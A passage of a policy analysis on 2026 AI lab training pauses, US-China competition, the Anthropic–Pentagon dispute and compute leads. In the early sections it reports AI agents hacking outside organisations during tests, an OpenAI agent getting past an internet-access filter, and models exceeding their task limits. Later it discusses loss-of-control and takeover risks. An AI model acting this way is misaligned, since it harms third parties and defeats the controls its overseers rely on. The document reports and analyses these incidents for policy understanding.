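| Anthropic, August | Some training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Break-ins by Claude during tests | Other training; the release of Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Meta, by mid-September | The launch of a Muse model; length unclear | Safety and security concerns | Unclear |
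| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models; no end date | An agent's escape from internet restrictions | Work on less capable models |
| OpenAI, late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Work on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | A higher standard of safety | Smaller research projects; sales of existing models |
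| Anthropic, November (trial) | Use of its strongest new models in capability research, for 14 days after training | The danger of recursive self-improvement | Security and safety research |

OpenAI's August pause was the first. It covered reinforcement learning for models OpenAI intended to release, and the company had already paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week later, so the pause did not keep its new flagship model off the market for long.

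Anthropic's first pause in training followed break-ins by its own models. On 30 July, after checking 141,000 test runs, the company announced that Claude had hacked three organisations (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). The models had been tested without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. About a month later, Anthropic said it had paused some training for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

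The pause also affected Anthropic's products. The company moved about 150 product engineers to teams working on security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing new features for a time, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its old work. This rule is better than a fixed number of weeks because a team that falls behind on security cannot just wait for the pause to end. But Anthropic set the criteria itself and judged whether its teams had met them. It released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it disclosed the pause.

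OpenAI's September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the pause came after one of the company's agents got past a filter on internet access during a training run on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a model after training, and tool use means letting it operate other software.) The Associated Press instead connected the pause with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

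OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had better safeguards. It had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready for government testing before the end of November, so either the pause ended fairly quickly or OpenAI had already done much of the work on that model.

The shelved release probably did more harm to OpenAI's position in the market. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, which many users considered the best model available. Six days later the public learned that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. KTVU attributed the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks. By holding it back, OpenAI gave up its quickest response to a strong rival product. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason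 for the decision, since a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product.

In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed the launch of its Muse AI over safety concerns, while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In August, Meta had disclosed that a Muse model broke into another company during a security test. The delay fits Zuckerberg's argument, since a company that delays a model when it finds a problem may not need an industry-wide rule. But one delay of unclear length is little evidence that companies will do this reliably.

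### The delay that followed no incident

Anthropic's November delay differs from the others because, according to Amodei, no incident caused it. He says he will postpone pretraining again if safety and security have not improved enough by January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, says he called the six-week delay "substantial" given how close the competition is. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, so six weeks is about a fifth of that lead.

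Anthropic is using the time to reassign staff and tighten security. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety-related work from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and more than 100 others are to follow, Mynavi News reports. Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models on separate computer clusters that few employees can use. It is also reviewing the tasks and data it trains models on. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that the company has dealt with more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses.

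These transfers could slow Anthropic's progress more than the late start does. Anthropic can make up some of the lost weeks with the smaller experiments it is continuing, but it cannot easily replace a hundred specialists who have stopped working on capabilities. Their security work, however, may later allow the company to train stronger models with less risk.

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. In November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. At that rate, even if the company stopped completely for six weeks, it could still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 21 months at the earlier rate. A delay of this size therefore slows Anthropic only slightly,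 and it is most useful if the security work done in those weeks makes every later model safer.

The 14-day trial addresses the use of AI models to develop new ones. After Anthropic trains a model more capable than any before it, researchers will wait two weeks before using it to improve the next generation. If the model passes internal safety checks, they may use it for security and safety research during that time. The wait gives people a chance to study a new model before it influences its successor. But Amodei wants the law to require a wait of at least 60 days, more than four times as long. Two weeks may be enough to find an obvious fault, but probably not one that appears only rarely or in long tasks.

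### What the labs kept selling

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, in the same month that it had planned to start pretraining the next model. The two share the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while Mythos is available only to organisations that Anthropic has approved for research in those fields. The new version was up to 30 per cent faster than the last and cost less to use. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, notes that this was Anthropic's first release since METR's report on its pace.

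Even in this release, Anthropic accepted one safety cost by giving up sales of the less restricted version to customers it has not approved. It also made the safeguards less of a burden. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that in early testing the new Fable blocked about 55 per cent fewer harmless requests than Fable 5.1. If the safeguards stop as many dangerous requests as before, this is an improvement. It also shows that a lab can accept safeguards more easily than a slower pace, because better engineering can reduce the inconvenience to customers.

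A delay to pretraining reduces sales only later, when the next model arrives late, because customers keep buying existing models in the meantime. Anthropic earned more than 80 per cent of its revenue in a recent quarter from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

The delay could cost Anthropic roughly $2.7 billion in revenue per quarter, based on its third-quarter sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the second. The estimate assumes that revenue would keep growing at that rate and that the delay would push all the growth back by six weeks, leaving revenue in each quarter about 16 per cent lower than it otherwise would have been. This is a high estimate, because sales of existing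 models would keep growing and Anthropic could use some of the spare compute to serve customers.

### How the stock market listing adds pressure

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, Yeni Şafak reports. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised about $81 billion, the largest ever. Such warnings protect a company from lawsuits and are not forecasts, but this one does show that Anthropic and its lawyers regard its safety measures as a competitive risk that shareholders should know about.

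Public shareholders have little formal power to make Anthropic go faster or to stop its founders from delaying a model. Ordinary shares carry votes, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the voting power on most matters. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) goes further and says that public shareholders will have "zero voice". A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects.

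The company's spending commitments are a more direct source of pressure. Yeni Şafak reports that since late 2025 Anthropic has promised to pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026. It owes most of this money no matter how its business does. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that the company's income depends mainly on how much customers use its models. Slow growth could therefore leave it short of cash. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could afford a delay of a few weeks, but a slowdown of a year or more would be much harder to afford.

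Prices are also falling. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 per cent in September, after OpenAI made a much larger cut in July. Yeni Şafak cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months. A lab that stops improving its models will therefore soon compete with much cheaper products. OpenAI is under this pressure too, although it does not plan to sell shares to the public until 2027.

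On thezvi's reading, the prospectus also shows that Anthropic's business plan depends on recursive self-improvement and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Yet Amodei wants to slow this process down. David Hsu, a Wharton professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. The 14-day wait is compatible with both aims because it slows recursive self-improvement without preventing it, but a much longer wait would force the company to choose between them.

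Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. This is weak evidence that markets reward caution, because investors may have been reacting to Claude's abilities instead. The essay announcing the delay also described how Claude had helped the company replace outside software with its own. That passage attracted attention, and the shares of several software companies fell.

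### Did the labs pay for safety?

One reading of 2026 is that labs will make sacrifices for safety even when their rivals do not. Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence, since no incident forced it and no competitor promised to match it. It also went beyond what investors could have expected from the October prospectus, which, according to thezvi, indicated that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would take further steps on pacing only together with the rest of the industry. Five weeks later it had taken two further steps alone. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra when a rival had the stronger product also supports this reading.

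A more sceptical reading is that the slowdowns were short, mostly followed incidents, and left each company in about the same competitive position. This fits the summer pauses well. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training at roughly the same time, so neither gave the other much time to get ahead. Both also had selfish reasons to act after their models had attacked other organisations. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A pause that makes another such incident less likely may save a company money, so even a company with no rivals might have paused.

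The sceptical reading explains the November delay less well. Anthropic may hope to gain a better reputation or an easier time with regulators, but a company that cared only about its position would have had little reason to move so many specialists away from capabilities work. Even so, Anthropic could bear the delay. Together, the slowdowns suggest that labs can delay by a few weeks for safety despite competition. They do not show what a lab would do if safety required a six-month delay and a rival was about to overtake it.

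The labs have refused to promise anything on that scale by themselves. In June Anthropic said that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules (both reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In its response to Amodei's November essay, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI may become, but also asked for common standards so that careful companies would not lose to careless ones. Both companies can therefore support a slowdown in principle and keep developing AI until someone else acts.

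Amodei rejects a complete stop as impractical and undesirable, but says that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". In his response to the essay, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would know when that point had come. The objection is serious because Anthropic no longer has a published rule that would force it to stop whatever its rivals did. Staff and outsiders could have held the company to such a rule, but a change in its leaders' beliefs is much harder to dispute.

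Most of the evidence about these slowdowns also comes from the companies themselves. Outsiders can see when a lab releases a model, but not which training runs it has stopped. The length of Anthropic's delay depends on whether it would otherwise have begun pretraining in November, which only Anthropic knows. The numbers of people it moved and the statement that no incident prompted the decision come from Anthropic too, as does Amodei's claim that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. OpenAI is likewise the source for what it paused in August and September.

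Companies do not always volunteer information about safety incidents. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and KTVU reports that Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. METR's review of Anthropic's pace was more reliable than a company announcement because METR's researchers saw internal data. Evaluators embedded in a company could check a claimed pause in the same way if they had access to the training schedule.

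Anthropic's decision in January will be a harder test than the original delay. Postponing again would hurt the company more if OpenAI or Google had released a stronger model by then, and public shareholders would be scrutinizing the choice.

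## Does national security policy push labs to go faster or slower?

A lab deciding whether to delay a model has to consider its government as well as its competitors. US policy pushes labs in both directions. Officials say the country must stay ahead of China and treat a slowdown as a danger. But the government also tests models for dangerous abilities and wants labs to be better protected from spies, and both can make it less risky for a lab to slow down.

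### The case for staying ahead

The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain the most economically and militarily. The plan mainly proposes lighter regulation, more data centres and faster adoption of AI by the armed forces, and it does not propose slowing down. It also recommends research into how models work and how to control them, partly because the armed forces cannot rely on systems whose behaviour they cannot predict.

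President Trump held to this position after Amodei called for pacing in September. Speaking in Ireland the next day, he said "we can put guardrails" on AI but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (KIOS's *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, 2026). He also suggested that winning the race would itself help with the risks (ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). In a later post, he said the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that more guardrails could cause the country to lose its lead (NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*).

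By November Trump was more open to shared rules, but he had not changed his mind about speed. After meeting Xi, he said the two had agreed to "some joint guardrails", though L.A. Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026) notes that he gave no specifics. Treasury Secretary Bessent's speech that month described talks with China about testing models and reporting serious incidents, with no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

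Bessent has made the starkest case for speed. On 8 September he said that if China were to "pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter" (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). He argued that even missile defences would not help, and added, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*).

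The case for going faster is serious. If advanced AI can break into military networks and speed up weapons research, a country that falls far enough behind may be unable to defend itself or catch up. Leading also has a safety benefit. The Action Plan notes that the dangers in American models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have, so a country with a lead of several months can use that time to prepare its defences. If China keeps going, an American slowdown shortens that time without preventing anyone from building the dangerous system.

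*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes a race but uses numbers to show why a government might join one. Suppose the United States is about to build *superintelligence*, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. It estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the system if it goes ahead, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will then go ahead, despite the 10 per cent risk to all of humanity. But an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese system to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

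Bessent warns about China pulling away, but the United States leads by about seven months, so it could delay for six weeks and still be ahead. His argument supports keeping a lead, but not making it as large as possible whatever the risk. Trump's idea that winning would help with the risks is also more plausible for attacks by foreign hackers than for loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, came from a lab in the leading country.

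Some people close to the administration say that labs are free to slow down by themselves. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and to stop pretending they needed permission. He added that they had a selfish motive, since they could be liable for a cyberattack that their products made possible. A lab can delay its own model, as several did in 2026, but a rival can use the delay to get ahead. The labs were asking the government to solve that problem.

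### How the government changes the cost of caution

Defence contracts can discourage some kinds of caution and encourage others. A military customer that wants to use a model for any lawful purpose will object to a lab's limits on its use. The same customer will pay for reliability, because a model that ignores instructions is dangerous in a military operation. The Action Plan therefore calls for the Pentagon's research agency to help lead a programme on understanding and controlling AI. Such work gives labs a commercial reason to do some of the safety research they need anyway.

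Classified work probably makes pacing harder. The Action Plan calls for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use, and for more computing systems that can handle secret information. Secrecy is reasonable for intelligence data, but it hides a model's capabilities from rivals and the public. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A lab that suspects a competitor of having a stronger model in secret government use also has less reason to trust that competitor's promise to slow down.

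Security requirements can slow a lab at first but make it easier to be cautious later. UA.News reports, for example, that Anthropic's separate computing clusters are meant to make it harder to steal its model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Such work takes staff and time away from new capabilities. But a lab with poor security cannot safely use its lead to slow down, because a thief can erase the lead overnight. The Action Plan calls for defence and intelligence agencies to help labs guard against hackers and disloyal employees. Such help reduces what a lab must give up to be safe, especially if every lab gets it.

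The government can also influence who may use a model. In June 2026, foreign nationals lost access to Anthropic's strongest models. A suspension like this reduces a lab's sales but does not stop it from training the next model, so it does little to slow the growth of capabilities. Its effect on caution depends on which labs lose customers and how they can get them back. If better safeguards restore access, the lab has a reason to invest in them. If only the lab that is most open about its model's dangers loses customers, other labs will disclose less about the dangers of their own models.

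Some controls may slow labs down unintentionally. Trump threatened in November to impose "tremendous penalties" on American companies that build data centres abroad, saying that China would take the facilities. If he did, a lab that could not find enough land and electricity in the United States would have to wait for computing power. The Action Plan also proposes giving the Defense Department priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency, which could leave labs with less computing power for training and safety tests.

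Government testing for cyber and biological risks more clearly reduces what a lab gives up by being careful. The Action Plan assigns this testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and to agencies with expertise in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A lab cannot easily get this expertise itself, since much of it is secret. Testing takes time, but no lab falls behind if its rivals have to wait for the same tests. Under the Action Plan, however, CAISI works in partnership with developers and cannot block a release, so a lab in a hurry can still release its model.

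### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The best-documented conflict between a lab's caution and a military customer's demands is over how the customer may use a model, not how fast the lab develops it. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the armed forces use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon replied that it must be free to put technology it has bought to any lawful use.

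Both positions have merit. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate people's rights, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. The Pentagon is concerned that a private supplier could decide which lawful operations the armed forces can carry out. A commander also needs to know before an operation what a system will refuse to do.

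On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, though the government could have simply hired another supplier. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the government had previously reserved this label for foreign adversaries. The designation required every military contractor to cut commercial ties with Anthropic.

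The courts have since given Anthropic one victory and one defeat:

- On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures.
- On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims and called the designation "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond.
- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, made under a different rule, by two votes to one.

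The appeals court accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the rule depends on what a company does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic had acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use such restrictions to block national security work that its contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

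The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Judge Lin's decision also remained in effect, but it never required the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. The department had planned to finish phasing Claude out by 30 September. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering a further appeal.

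Losing the contract cost Anthropic little, since even its maximum value was only about 1 per cent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The order to contractors was much more threatening because it reached customers who had no part in the dispute, and Anthropic warned that it could lose billions of dollars. Yet the company's sales kept growing quickly, and investors still bought its shares in November. This suggests that a lab with a large civilian business can afford to refuse the Pentagon, though the evidence is limited because Judge Lin had blocked the broadest measures within a month. A lab that depended on military customers might have given in.

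The appeals ruling may matter most for its effect on safeguards in general. Labs train their models to refuse to help people make weapons or break into networks, but armed forces may have lawful reasons to do both. If such a restriction can count as a supply chain risk, a lab that wants defence work has a reason to remove it, or at least to offer the Pentagon a version without it. This showed other labs that the government may punish a company for one kind of caution, even while officials say that companies are free to be careful. It did not require Anthropic to train its models faster.

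### Could a single state-led project go more slowly?

More radically, the government could combine the leading American labs into one project, or run its own. Supporters often compare this with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. Current policy favours private companies instead.

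The best safety argument for such a project is that it would end the race between American labs. The project's managers would have to protect only their lead over China, which is longer than the labs' leads over one another. Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge for a similar reason. The state could also protect the project's models with the security it uses for military secrets, and the managers would not have to satisfy shareholders or release a new product every few months.

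These advantages depend on what the government wants. A project created to win a race will probably use its lead to get further ahead. Merging the American labs could also alarm China, because its competitor's best researchers and computers would be working together under government direction. In the Armstrong model, greater enmity can cancel the benefit of a longer lead.

Better security has drawbacks too. Katzke and Futerman point out that cutting computers off from outside networks and watching employees closely may drive away talented researchers. Concentrating the project in a few places also makes it easier to destroy in a single attack. And no security is perfect. Spies passed the original Manhattan Project's secrets to the Soviet Union.

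### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman take two assumptions from people who want the United States to race to superintelligence and ask what follows from them. One is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a *decisive military advantage*, including the ability to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not argue that superintelligence is near, or that anyone would necessarily lose control of it.

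The first danger Katzke and Futerman identify is war. Nuclear powers are safe from attack because they can strike back, so a project that threatened that ability would endanger China's and Russia's survival. Either might attack American data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope of avoiding a nuclear war. They note that Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which gives a rival reason to worry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

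They consider three ways in which the United States might escape this danger:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
- The project might stay secret. This is unlikely, because it would need enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers.
- China might think it could win and so prefer to compete. But then the race would be very close, and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

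Espionage creates a related problem. If China can steal the project's results, it can keep up, and the United States gains little by racing. If it cannot, it has a stronger reason to attack.

The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat the world's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if its developers lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would probably require a very sudden jump in ability, since a rival could match gradual progress. Such a jump would leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control, and competition would push them to spend even less time on it.

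The third danger is that a coup at home would become much easier, because the few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Winning a race meant to protect democracy from authoritarian rule could therefore cause a country to lose its own democracy. A fast and secret project would also give the public and the courts little chance to set limits on its leaders.

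Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a *trust dilemma*, another name for the stag hunt. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so it should hold back if p is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is why they think monitoring of an agreement could be good enough even if it were far from perfect. But the figures are only illustrative, and if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each country would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other will hold back.

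The argument is persuasive to a government that accepts both assumptions and wants only security. Such a government would gain little more from winning than from mutual restraint, so even a modest risk of disaster is a reason to hold back. But the Action Plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance and predicts great economic benefits from it. A government that values victory for its own sake, and thinks loss of control very unlikely, may prefer to race even if it is sure that its rival will not. It would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance about its rival's intentions would not be enough to stop it from racing.

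A Chinese attack is also less certain than the paper suggests, because it could start the war that China wanted to avoid. China might instead accept a dangerous American project and hope to catch up, especially if it doubted that the project would give the United States a decisive advantage.

The paper is also narrower than its title may suggest. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general lead in technology without racing for superintelligence, and they think a treaty covering all AI would be unworkable. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial work. This has become harder, because the labs now earn their revenue from the same general-purpose models they use to build more capable ones. A government that limited only projects labelled as superintelligence could leave most of the race unrestricted.

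## If one country slowed down alone, would its rival overtake it?

An American slowdown would probably slow Chinese developers too, because they rely heavily on American models and chips. American officials who oppose a slowdown usually assume instead that those developers would carry on at the same speed and take the lead. The United States could probably delay by a few months and stay ahead. A delay of a year or more would be much riskier, especially if AI systems begin to do most of the work of improving AI.

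### How large is the lead?

Epoch AI's average of seven months comes from an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since 2023 the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The average may also hide a recent narrowing. By the summer of 2026, AISI had found that China's leading open models performed as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 that gap was six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

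By some measures, American models have hardly any lead over Chinese ones. War on the Rocks cites a Stanford report in which the gap on the Arena leaderboard fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. Arena ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer, and many everyday questions do not need the strongest model, so two models can be nearly level on Arena and far apart on hard tasks. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the American and British governments jointly judged it to be about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, a gap that matters more to a security service than the ranking.

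The Chinese developer DeepSeek itself said that its V4 model trailed the best models by three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Most estimates of the gap fall between about four and nine months. ChinaTalk's estimate, which allows for unreleased American models, is at the top of that range.

### What would giving up compute cost?

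The Institute for Progress has also estimated the lead from what developers put into their models, using a method ChinaTalk explains. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, the American labs' 16-fold compute advantage alone should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute then used evidence such as DeepSeek's published distillation experiments to estimate that China recovers about 6.5 of those months by copying. This leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to Epoch AI's average.

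A sixteen-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months (13 ÷ 4). 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* makes the same conversion in reverse when it compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips, which is two doublings, or 6.5 months. The table applies this rate to a cut in American compute, with Chinese compute unchanged.

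| Share of US compute given up | Remaining advantage | Lead from compute alone | Lead if copying closes half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Three quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| Seven eighths | 2 times | 3.3 months | 1.6 months |

The last column assumes that copying is worth less when the leader is closer. If copying were always worth 6.5 months, giving up half of US compute would leave a lead of about three months, and giving up three quarters would leave no lead.

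These figures are based on the assumption that every doubling is worth the same number of months and that nothing else changes. They are also for a single cut, after which compute grows equally fast in both countries. Under a fixed cap, the United States would lose another 3.25 months of its compute lead each time China doubled its compute. A deep cut might also shorten the US lead by more than the table shows, since labs use compute to test new methods as well as to train models.

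The starting ratio is uncertain too. In August the Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* put the American compute advantage at only ten-fold and the lead at about eight months. Citing an industry estimate, it said that ending distillation could add another seven months. A ten-fold advantage is 3.3 doublings, so a 15-month lead works out at about 4.5 months per doubling, and giving up half of US compute would shorten the lead by more than the table shows. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 per cent, a ratio of about five. At 3.25 months per doubling, a five-fold advantage would produce a lead of nearly eight months even if China copied nothing. If that ratio is closer to the truth, distillation may explain much less of China's progress than the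 institute thinks.

### Why the follower would slow down too

American labs now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This training takes a lot of compute because a model has to attempt a task many times before it finds an approach that works. A follower can skip much of the search by training on the leader's successful answers. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Matching a frontier model takes far more data, but Anthropic says five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

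A release can help competitors even if they copy nothing from it. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, the first OpenAI model that worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1, but the release showed other developers that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a similar model four months later.

If the leader stops releasing better models, its followers lose both kinds of help. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil other firms' models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. He thought that copying could bring a company close to the frontier but would rarely take it further. An unnamed person told Reuters that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 model is late partly because American labs have become better at blocking distillation, according to The Business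 Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. American labs did not slow down in either case, but both cases suggest that a Chinese developer makes slower progress without access to their newest outputs.

In December 2026, ChinaTalk used this reasoning to compare two policies that the United States could adopt alone. The first would limit the inputs or methods labs use to develop AI, for example by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to use up part of the American lead, but not all. The second would let labs keep developing models but require them to delay each release longer for safety testing. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the real gap and perhaps widen it, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer to learn from each new model.

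Delaying releases could widen the American lead over China. Suppose American labs finish a model two months before they release it, and Chinese developers need seven months after the release to match it by copying it. China is then nine months behind the best model inside an American lab. Suppose also that Chinese developers would need 13 months to match a finished American model without copying it. If the labs waited six months longer before each release, copying would let Chinese developers match a model only 15 months after it was finished, so they would do better to work without copying. The American lead would then grow from nine months to 13.

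However, the gap between the models on sale would shrink from seven months to five. American labs would lose some revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. Companies that use AI to defend their networks would also have to wait for new models, unless the labs gave them early access.

Delaying a release also does little about dangers that arise before it, because labs keep improving their models internally. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on unreleased models.

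### When the follower might not slow down

If an American lab slowed down, a Chinese developer would not immediately slow down too, because it could keep learning from models already on sale. It might close much of the gap before it ran out of material. Copying alone would not take it past the leader, but it would then need only a modest advance of its own to get ahead.

Chinese labs may also be better at making such advances than the estimates imply. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's design and denies that they came from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Z.ai says a model it released in November performs as well as models about three or four times its size. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the copying that Anthropic documented earlier had a "very mixed" effect. IAPS's *AI Distillation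 Attacks* says distillation does not always improve the weaker model, because the new material can interact unpredictably with what the model has already learned.

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that repeated copying explains China's steady lag of a few months better than independent work does. But if compute drives progress, a steady ratio of Chinese to American compute would also produce a steady lag. Chinese labs' shortage of compute is better evidence that they would struggle to pull ahead on their own. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

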